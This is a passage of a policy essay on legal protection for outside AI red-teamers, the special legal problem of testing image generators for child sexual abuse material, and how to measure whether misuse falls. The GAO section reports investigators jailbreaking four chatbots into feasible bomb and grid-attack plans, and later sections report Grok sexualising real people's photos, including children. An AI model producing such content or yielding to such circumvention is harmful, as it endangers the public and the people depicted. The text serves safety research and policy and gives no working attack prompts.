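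The group also reviewed the policies of seven major developers. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that none offered comprehensive protection. Some companies paid for reports of security flaws, but few encouraged research into unsafe behaviour. For example, their policies did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess threats to US national security. Some developers had access programmes for selected researchers, but Longpre and colleagues considered these a poor substitute because the companies chose who took part. They also reported a strong impression that knowing an OpenAI employee improved an applicant's chances.

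More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. According to Klyman and colleagues, several companies said they would not change their policies until the government compelled them to.

### What security researchers already have

People who look for flaws in ordinary software have more protection. Many companies publish safe harbours for them, and the rules for reporting flaws are well established. In 2022 the US Department of Justice added a charging policy under which "good-faith security research should not be charged". To qualify, the researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, avoid harming people, and use the results mainly to promote security or safety.

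This only partly helps AI testers. If someone can steal other users' conversations from a chatbot, that is clearly a security flaw. But when a chatbot writes racist abuse on request, its code may be working as intended, so it is unclear whether the policy would cover someone who tests for that. Longpre and colleagues therefore extend the definition to any behaviour that the developer's usage policy normally forbids.

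The policy is also weaker than a law. It guides federal prosecutors but doesn't stop a company from suing a tester, and a later administration could withdraw it without Congress's approval.

### What AI testers have gained since 2024

Testers have since gained some certainty about copyright. Klyman, Longpre and others had asked the US Copyright Office to exempt AI safety research from section 1201. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner supported the request. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Office clarified that common AI research techniques do not violate the section. But researchers could still face claims under computer-misuse law, as Klyman and colleagues had warned.

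Developers have mostly offered protection through specific programmes, such as the bounties for weapons-related failures, Anthropic's open channel for cyber jailbreaks, trusted access for cybersecurity and the embedded evaluations. A researcher whose work fits one of these is much better protected than in 2024, but someone who wants to test a chatbot for racist abuse or dangerous medical advice still has to rely on the developer's general terms.

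Longpre and colleagues cite HackerOne, a bounty platform that runs reward programmes for other companies, as an existing example of protection for hackers who follow rules agreed in advance. Such a platform can spread standard terms to many companies at once, but each company still has to agree that the rules cover unsafe answers as well as security flaws.

In the United States, the defence budget law for 2024 required the Department of Defense to create a bounty for finding security vulnerabilities, but not other flaws, in the AI models it was adopting. Klyman and colleagues drafted an amendment to add unsafe behaviour to the bounty. They also wanted Congress to extend a proposed safe harbour for social media research to cover companies that provide generative AI.

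### Why child sexual abuse material is the hardest case

A developer can promise not to sue a tester, but it can't give permission to commit a crime. The obvious way to test whether an image generator will produce CSAM is to ask for it, but if the safeguard fails, the tester has made an illegal image.

Testers' good intentions often make no difference under laws against child sexual abuse material (CSAM). OpenAI has pointed out that the US ban covers even simulated material. Germany punishes making, possessing and distributing CSAM, according to *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). In Britain, Home Office minister Lord Hanson told the House of Lords that testers could face prosecution if they created illegal images, as Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records.

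A position paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn describes who can lawfully do what in the United States. The table is based on Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*.

| Activity | General public | AI developers | Reporting hotlines, such as NCMEC | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access CSAM | No | Only in limited cases | Yes | Yes |
| Use hashes of known CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
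| Train a filter on CSAM | No | Only in limited cases | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM to test a model | No | No | No | Yes |

Most outside researchers are in the first column. The hotlines know the material best, but they can't test whether a model will produce more of it. The police can run such tests but may lack the money or technical skill. Developers either test with harmless substitutes or avoid the subject.

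### Tests that avoid producing the material

The substitutes are called proxy concepts. Kale and colleagues used them to study whether an image generator can combine two things it has only seen separately, because a model that has learned about children and about adult pornography might combine them even if its training data contained no CSAM. They trained models on pictures of blond people and, separately, of people in glasses, and the models could then draw blond people in glasses without having seen an example. Cretu and colleagues also used glasses as a stand-in for nudity. Their models could still draw children wearing glasses after the researchers had removed 94% of the pictures of children from the training data.

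These experiments help in choosing a defence, since they suggest that removing known CSAM from the training data won't be enough by itself. They can't show whether a particular product is safe. A developer may have added filters that respond to sexual content involving children but ignore glasses, so a tester could succeed with the proxy even if the safeguard is strong. A safeguard could also pass a proxy test but fail to block CSAM.

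Kale and colleagues list other methods that would avoid making a finished picture. Image generators typically start from random noise and refine it in steps, so a tool might detect a forbidden image early and stop the process. Researchers could also examine a model's internal activity for signs that it can combine the two concepts, or look for ways to learn what was in its training data without asking it for illegal images. Kale and colleagues present these as open problems. Nobody has yet explored whether internal activity can reveal this ability, and researchers who looked for models trained on CSAM to check the method could face legal risk.

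The paper therefore treats image-free testing as only a partial answer. It also asks policymakers to let vetted institutions test models directly, within narrow limits and under secure conditions. It considers the opposing view that better laws would make most of the new techniques unnecessary, but supports both the legal changes and the techniques. That seems right, because a legal exception would probably cover few organisations, and everyone else would still need a lawful way to test.

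### Proposals in the United States

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford HAI, has made the best-known case for a change in federal law. In Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, she argues that tens of millions of people use the major companies' models every day, so the law should encourage those companies to make the models as safe as they can. At present it discourages them. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes her January 2026 New York Times article, in which she writes that current laws do not distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, and that this scares companies away from rigorous testing.

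Pfefferkorn wrote that article after xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people. She called for immediate hearings in Congress and compared the situation with computer security. According to Newser's summary, the Justice Department protected good-faith researchers in that field only after major Russian hacks.

The comparison supports her point about delay, but CSAM testers need stronger protection than the 2022 policy gave. A company's lawyers are unlikely to rely on a policy that the next attorney general might cancel when deciding whether to approve a test that could produce evidence of a serious crime. A federal charging policy would also leave state prosecutors free to bring charges, and by August 2025, 45 states had laws against AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM.

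In *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (April 2026), a set of legislative proposals, OpenAI asks each state to create a safe harbour for good-faith efforts to detect and report child exploitation, preserve evidence, develop protective technology, and carry out safety research and red teaming. It accepts that the states can't solve the problem alone, and also asks for clear federal protection for testing with images, in cooperation with the Justice Department.

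OpenAI also wants states to clarify that attempting to produce CSAM is a crime even if the model refuses. This would let prosecutors act against people who repeatedly try to get past a safeguard, but red teams do that too. If a state adopted the attempt offence without the safe harbour, a tester could be at risk of prosecution even when every safeguard worked.

OpenAI's wording has two weaknesses. It excludes "negligent, reckless, or unlawful conduct" from the safe harbour, which could cancel the protection if the test itself is unlawful. A statute would therefore have to state explicitly that the permitted tests are legal. The wording also refers mainly to "providers", meaning companies like OpenAI, so lawmakers would need to decide whether a university or charity could test a provider's model, especially uninvited.

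### The British scheme for authorised testers

Britain has gone further in law, although its scheme does not seem to protect anyone yet. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The defence would cover investigating whether somebody has made or adapted a technology to create illegal material, or testing whether it can be used that way.

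The power covers offences of making, sharing or possessing indecent images of children, as well as offences involving extreme pornography and intimate images. It also covers a new offence of making or possessing a "child sexual abuse image-generator", which carries up to five years in prison but is not yet in force. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) says this offence is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. The testing defence would let approved organisations hold such a model to study it.

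Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, but they only create the power to set up the scheme. Before anybody can use the defence, the government must make regulations, both Houses of Parliament must approve them, and the Secretary of State must authorise the tester. The government does not appear to have made any by early December 2026, so British testers should assume that the old prohibitions still apply.

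Who may test models, and under what conditions, is also undecided. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes CSAM online, as possible testers. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects only "a small number of organisations" to do the testing. AISI and the Home Office are to consult industry, child-safety groups, police and academics on conditions that prevent leaks, limit what testers do and protect their wellbeing.

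An authorised tester could run into the problems that Longpre and colleagues described. The defence would apply to the offences listed in section 112, which do not include computer misuse, and section 111 gives testers no right to use a company's model. A developer could still close a charity's account or sue it for breach of contract. If the model ran on American servers, British authorisation would not change the tester's position under American law. A charity would need the developer's cooperation as well as the minister's permission, or would have to use models it can run itself in Britain.

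### Objections and replies

People who want CSAM might pretend to be testers. This is a serious objection to a broad safe harbour, under which a court would have to decide afterwards whether a defendant had acted in good faith. It is much weaker against the British approach, because someone caught with illegal images can't invent a prior authorisation. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) also provides for suspending or withdrawing authorisations and for fining testers who break their conditions. Requiring prior approval would exclude many useful testers, so for most AI research it is reasonable to protect people who follow published rules instead. But prior approval is worth requiring for CSAM, even if some useful testers are excluded.

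Klyman and colleagues go further in defending their general proposal, claiming that safety testing adds no risk because foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway. That claim is too strong, since adversaries won't find every flaw and a tester's records can leak. Their better argument is that a safe harbour protects only people who obey strict rules.

A leak from CSAM testing would put new abuse images into circulation. Attackers would probably target authorised testers, as they already target organisations that hold developers' secrets. The conditions of authorisation could require testers to use isolated machines, involve very few staff and delete the images promptly. But a tester who deletes everything can't later prove what the model produced, so the rules would have to specify what evidence to keep and who may hold it. A written record of the request, the time and the result might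 often be enough.

Testing could also harm the children depicted and the people who check the images. A generated picture can resemble a real child, particularly if the model was trained on photographs of past abuse, and a victim may reasonably object to new images made for any purpose. Kale and colleagues warn that reviewers risk trauma. Testers could reduce these harms by never naming a real child or uploading a picture of one, and having software check results first, though neither harm would disappear entirely.

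A rule that testing stops at the first failure would also help. If a safeguard fails on 1% of requests, a test with 1,000 requests would produce about ten illegal images, but under this rule it would produce at most one. A run of 299 refusals would still be good evidence that the failure rate was below 1%. The tester would learn less about how often a weak safeguard fails, but one failure is enough to show that it needs repair.

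Under the British plan, a minister would authorise each testing organisation without a vote in Parliament, and could charge fees to recover costs. The government says the list may need to change quickly and that Parliament will already have approved the framework. This is a fair reason not to debate every application, but the government could still publish its criteria, the names of approved testers and its reasons for withdrawing approval. It should also authorise some testers with no financial tie to developers, because approving only the developers themselves would leave outsiders no better able to check their claims.

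Even a good scheme would leave much of the problem unsolved. According to Kale and colleagues, most AI-generated abuse material comes from open-source models, and AISI accepts that checks before release can't fully prevent misuse of models that people run themselves. Tests would therefore help most with hosted products.

Legal permission also doesn't ensure that companies will test their models. Some may prefer not to know the results, or may fear that critics will misread them. The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) warns that a higher count of harmful outputs can simply mean that a company has tested more. A safe harbour would at least remove the excuse that testing is illegal, but lawmakers will have to require testing if they want it to happen.

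## Measuring whether misuse has fallen

A test can show that somebody can misuse a model, but not how many people do or how much harm they cause. Developers can easily count the items they flag, the accounts they ban, the reports they receive and the failures they fix. Harm is harder to count because most of it happens outside the developer's systems and some victims never find out.

### Why more flags can be good or bad news

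Suppose people send a chatbot 1,000 harmful requests a week and its filter flags 600 of them. Six months later it flags 900 a week. A better filter may now be catching 90% of the same 1,000 requests, in which case the number it misses has fallen from 400 to 100. Or the filter may still catch only 60%, but of 1,500 harmful requests, so the number it misses has risen to 600. (The example leaves out false alarms, which make the count even harder to read.)

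A developer that has changed its filter can tell these cases apart by silently running the old filter alongside the new one. If the old filter still flags about 600 requests a week, the extra flags come from better detection. If it flags 900, abuse has probably grown. This comparison gets less reliable over time because attackers learn to avoid the old filter, so reviewers should also label a random sample of requests that neither filter flagged.

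The other easy counts are just as ambiguous:

| Count | Why it may rise when protection improves | Why it may rise when things get worse | What to measure as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | The filter catches more | More people attempt misuse | Harmful share of a random sample of unflagged items |
| Bans | The developer finds more offenders | Banned people open new accounts | Share of banned people who return |
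| User reports | Reporting becomes easier | Users see more harmful content | Share of users who saw harmful content, from a survey |
| Repairs | Staff fix failures faster | The model has more failures to fix | Success rate of new attacks after each repair |

Companies can also improve a count without solving the problem it is meant to track. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that the social network X met targets it had agreed with Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, for reviewing reports of suspect content more quickly, but that Ofcom was still concerned about how X handled illegal hate and terrorist content. Faster review matters to the person who complained, but the moderator can still make the wrong decision.

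Surveys of victims come closer to measuring harm. George Mason University's *Prevalence of Generative AI Sexualized Image Interactions by Adolescents* found that 36% of the Americans aged 13 to 17 it surveyed reported that someone had made a sexualised AI image of them without consent, and 33% reported that someone had distributed one. These figures are so high that another team should repeat the survey before anyone uses them as a baseline. The two figures may be close because teenagers mostly learn that an image exists when somebody shares it, in which case the survey misses images that their makers kept to themselves. A survey like this covers every tool, so it can't show which developer's safeguards worked, but it would detect abuse that had moved from one tool to another.

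The gravest harms are too rare for surveys to measure. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that, according to the authorities, gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada. It also reports that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model. A handful of such cases can't show a trend, and they come to light only if investigators or the developer look at the right account. Researchers therefore have to test the safeguards and infer the risk from the results.

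### Designs that could isolate the effect of outside access

To find out whether outside access reduces misuse, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it. The cleanest way is to introduce access in stages. A developer that planned to offer an outside filter to 200 deployers could pick 100 at random to receive it in January and give it to the others in July. In June, independent reviewers would label a random sample of answers from each group.

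Suppose a developer randomly assigns deployers to two groups and gives only the first an outside safety filter. Both groups start with 50 harmful answers per 100,000, and by June the first has 20 and the second has 40. The filter's effect is about 20 per 100,000, the difference between the groups. The second group's rate fell by 10 without the filter, perhaps because the developer had updated the model, so a before-and-after comparison of the first group alone would overstate the effect as 30. If a few deployers attract most of the abuse, random assignment could put them all in one group, so the developer should first sort deployers by past abuse and then assign them at random within each level.

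The reviewers must judge both groups in the same way. If they counted flags instead, the group with the extra filter would look worse because it had more flags. People whom the filter blocks may also move to products in the group without it, which would raise that group's misuse figure and make the filter look better than it is.

A cheaper method is to compare similar services. Researchers could track misuse at one developer that accepts outside tools and a rival that doesn't, starting before the first one opens its models. But a developer that volunteers is probably more careful in other ways and may strengthen its own filters at the same time, either of which could reduce misuse. The comparison would be more convincing if a new law forced one of them to open its models, because the developer would not have chosen the timing.

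Covert tests need no cooperation from the developer. Testers use ordinary accounts, so the developer can't identify them and treat them differently. Every few months they make the same kinds of requests, with the same level of skill and the same time limit. They change the wording each time because filters may have been trained on the old wording. These tests measure how well the safeguards work, but not how many people try to get past them.

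Researchers can also sample what a model produces for its users. This captures real use, including requests that testers would never think of, but it works only where the results are public.

The US government's tests of four chatbots and the studies of Grok, both described below, used the last two methods. None isolates the effect of outside access, because none compares a developer before and after it allowed that access. They do show how much outsiders can measure and where those measurements can mislead.

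### Hours of work as a measure

Persistent testers usually succeed eventually, so how long they take can be more informative than whether they succeed. For example, Anthropic's testing went 1,700 hours without a universal failure, while Britain's AI Security Institute found one in GPT-5.5 in six hours.

If testers find failures at a steady average rate, finding none in 1,700 hours suggests that the average wait is at least about 570 hours. The average is much less certain after a single find at six hours, and could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 240 hours. So GPT-5.5 looks easier to break, even allowing for luck. But the two groups of testers may have differed in skill and in what they counted as universal, and Anthropic was reporting on its own safeguards.

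The hours would be better evidence if the same government team tested the same model before and after a repair. If the team needed six hours to find a successful attack before release, then tried new techniques for 60 hours after the repair without success, that would be good evidence that the repair had made attacks harder, at least for people like them.

Bounties could supply similar figures, since many people attack the same safeguard. The number of rewards paid is a poor measure on its own, because it rises with the size of the reward and the number of participants as well as the number of flaws. A developer should also publish how many people took part, how long they worked and how many succeeded.

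### The GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, concluded in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse. In spring 2026 it tested the four most used platforms: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. It published the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report dated 16 October and released on 18 November.

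GAO consulted experts and chose two scenarios: a home-made bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labelled them A to D so that readers can't tell which company's product gave which result. Investigators then posed as ordinary users.

Each of the four platforms took less than 12 hours to produce a plan that GAO judged feasible, with a method and a specific location. All four refused a request, removed information or suspended the account at some point, but the investigators got past these safeguards every time with well-known techniques. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including, according to ABC News, the commander of a city bomb squad.

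The tests are strong evidence that the safeguards of spring 2026 did not reliably stop a persistent tester. They are weaker evidence of how often such a tester would succeed, because GAO tested each platform only once. If the chance of success were the same on every platform, four successes in four tests would be compatible with a chance as low as about 47%. The results also can't be used to rank the companies, because GAO withheld their names and did not give every platform the same scenario.

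The tests also show why flags are a poor measure of safety. Every platform's safeguards responded, so the developers might have recorded four successful interventions, yet every test ended with a usable plan. However, a developer that noticed a real user making such requests might have permanently banned the account or called the police before anyone used the answers in an attack. A longer test could measure this by recording how soon the developer took action that ended the attempt.

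GAO says the information wasn't new, but the platforms assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. The time saved is the main harm that the safeguards could have prevented, because some would-be attackers would give up if the work took that long. Investigators could measure the time saved by giving a second team the same task with only a search engine and comparing how far each team gets in 12 hours.

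GAO shared its findings with the companies that asked for them. All four told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests. A second round of tests could check this, but it would need to be larger. If the improvements had cut the chance of success to 50% on every platform, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that all four new tests would succeed, which would make it look as if nothing had changed.

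### Grok in the winter of 2025–26

xAI (now SpaceXAI) built its chatbot Grok into X, which has the same owner. In late 2025 X users could reply to somebody's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. Many asked it to undress women. Because the results were public, outsiders could measure the abuse without xAI's permission.

In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) analysed 20,000 images that Grok had posted between 25 December and 1 January at the request of about 8,500 users. Bouchaud did not select the images by subject, and used a Google model to classify them. About 53% showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions, but a sample that small could miss an error of up to about ten percentage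 points.

The model classified 2% of the images, or about 400, as showing somebody aged 18 or under. Bouchaud examined these by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. It classed about 65% as sexualised and found 101 sexualised images of children. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports the group's estimate that Grok had made three million sexualised images, more than 20,000 of them depicting children.

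The estimate of about 23,000 images of children comes from scaling up the 101 images in the sample to everything Grok produced in that period. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The definition matters more, since AI Forensics found less than a third as many images of minors in a sample of the same size. Its analysis covered slightly different dates, looked only for minimal attire and checked by hand only the images that the model had classified as showing minors. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the total as "at least" 23,000 images of CSAM, which overstates the certainty because the number is an estimate and some of the images may fall outside the legal definition of CSAM. Either sample is still enough to show abuse on an enormous scale.

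xAI made two main changes. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, although Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that the separate Grok app still let people make pictures for free. On 14 January, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), the company announced technical measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. These applied to paying users as well.

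AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that by 13–14 January the share of Grok's images on X showing minimal attire had fallen below 10%. This is a large fall, but the mix of users had changed as well as the safeguards. Verified users requested 22% of the images before the subscription rule and virtually all of them afterwards. This change could explain the whole fall only if less than 10% of verified users' images showed minimal attire in December, compared with about 65% of everyone else's. A gap that wide seems unlikely, so new filters probably explain at least part of the fall. AI Forensics could test this by comparing only verified users' images in its two samples.

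The fall was also limited to X. AI Forensics found that people could still make sexualised images of others with Grok on 20 January. It analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok, and the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. The brief doesn't explain how AI Forensics chose the conversations, so this result can't be compared directly with the samples from X.

Reuters reporters tested Grok itself, as described in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters submitted photographs of themselves and each other, clothed, and asked Grok to sexualise the images, often saying that the person pictured had not consented. Grok did so in 45 of 55 cases between 14 and 16 January, and in 29 of 43 cases on 27 and 28 January. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every identical or nearly identical request.

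The share of these requests that Grok fulfilled thus fell from 82% to 67%, but a fall of that size could be chance. The reporters would have needed about 130 requests in each round to detect it reliably. The comparison with rival chatbots is much clearer and shows that refusing such requests was technically possible. Not all of Grok's 24 failures to comply were due to safeguards. Only seven came with a message calling the request inappropriate, while others included generic errors or pictures of different people. Counting every failure as a successful block would therefore overestimate the safeguards.

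By June the evidence was still mixed. WIRED looked through hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos made without the subjects' consent, according to IBTimes UK. Researchers told WIRED that "undress" images of real people appeared to have become less common since January. Outsiders could no longer measure the total as they had on X, because the website kept users' creations private by default. Canada's Privacy Commissioner concluded that the companies had "not, to date, demonstrated the effectiveness of these safeguards". xAI was best placed to supply that evidence, since it could have let an independent team sample the private images or test the safeguards repeatedly.

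### What outsiders can do when a developer is unwilling

X already used some outside safety tools. AI Forensics notes that X matched images against fingerprints from StopNCII.org, a service that helps people block the spread of intimate images, but this couldn't catch pictures Grok had just made. A better tool would have helped only if xAI had chosen to install it and accept more refusals from Grok. At the time, xAI was promoting a "Spicy" mode for adult content.

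xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which commits companies to identify risks that include CSAM and intimate images made without consent. X had a legal duty under the EU's Digital Services Act to assess risks from its own service, but Vergnolle found that none of its three annual reports assessed Grok. One of them classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, so xAI may have had few staff to act on an outsider's report even if it had wanted to.

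Public measurement put pressure on xAI. AI Forensics published its first findings on 5 January, and xAI introduced its first restriction four days later. But French authorities had opened an investigation on 2 January, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, the same day that Ofcom began its inquiry. All of this happened too close together to show which pressure mattered most. By May, according to IBTimes UK, SpaceX had told potential investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities connected with Grok, which gives it a financial reason to prevent a repeat.

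The case is good evidence that voluntary access is not enough when a developer sees little reason to cooperate. Outsiders can count visible abuse and ask regulators to act, but they can't install a filter or inspect private results. Regulators can demand more, but they act slowly. Ofcom's investigation reached its decision phase only in October 2026, and the European Commission's was still open in early December. By then an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools had taken effect. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the best remedy if regulators don't enforce existing ones.

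### When blocked users move to another model

A better safeguard on one model may lead some people to switch to another model. Suppose people make 1,000 harmful attempts a week on a hosted model, and the developer raises the share of attempts it blocks from 80% to 95%. Successful attempts fall from 200 to 50 a week, so the developer can truthfully report a 75% drop.

If 40% of the 150 newly blocked attempts move to an unfiltered model and 90% of those succeed, the 60 moved attempts produce 54 successes, which brings the weekly total back up to 104. The net fall is then 96, or 48%. The developer would not see these 54 successes, because they happen on somebody else's model or on a user's own computer.

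If d is the number of newly blocked attempts, m the share that move and s their success rate on the other model,

net fall = d(1 − ms).

Since m and s can't exceed 100%, the net fall can't be negative as long as each blocked attempt leads to at most one attempt elsewhere. But people may try more often once nothing stops them. If each of the 60 attempts that moved became three, 162 would succeed, and the total would be 212, slightly more than before the improvement. The example also assumes that the people behind the 800 attempts already blocked don't change their behaviour. Some of them may have stayed only because a second or third try often worked, and they may leave when retrying stops working.

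Counting successful misuses treats them all as equally harmful, but people blocked on one model may switch to a less capable one. The weaker model would hinder someone attempting a difficult cyberattack much more than someone making a sexualised image to humiliate a classmate, since even a mediocre image generator can do that. Such displacement is therefore likely to undo more of the safety tools' benefit for sexualised images than for tasks that need the most capable models.

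Researchers could estimate displacement by asking victims which tool the abuser used, if they know, and repeating the survey after a major developer tightens its filters. They could also check whether traffic to unfiltered services rises then. If a developer introduced a filter in some countries before others, researchers could compare the changes between countries, which would help rule out a general rise in demand.

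People who could no longer make an image with Grok on X didn't need to find another company's model, because the separate Grok app was still free. The studies of Grok did not count how many people switched to the app. xAI itself could have prevented this switching by applying the same restrictions to both services.
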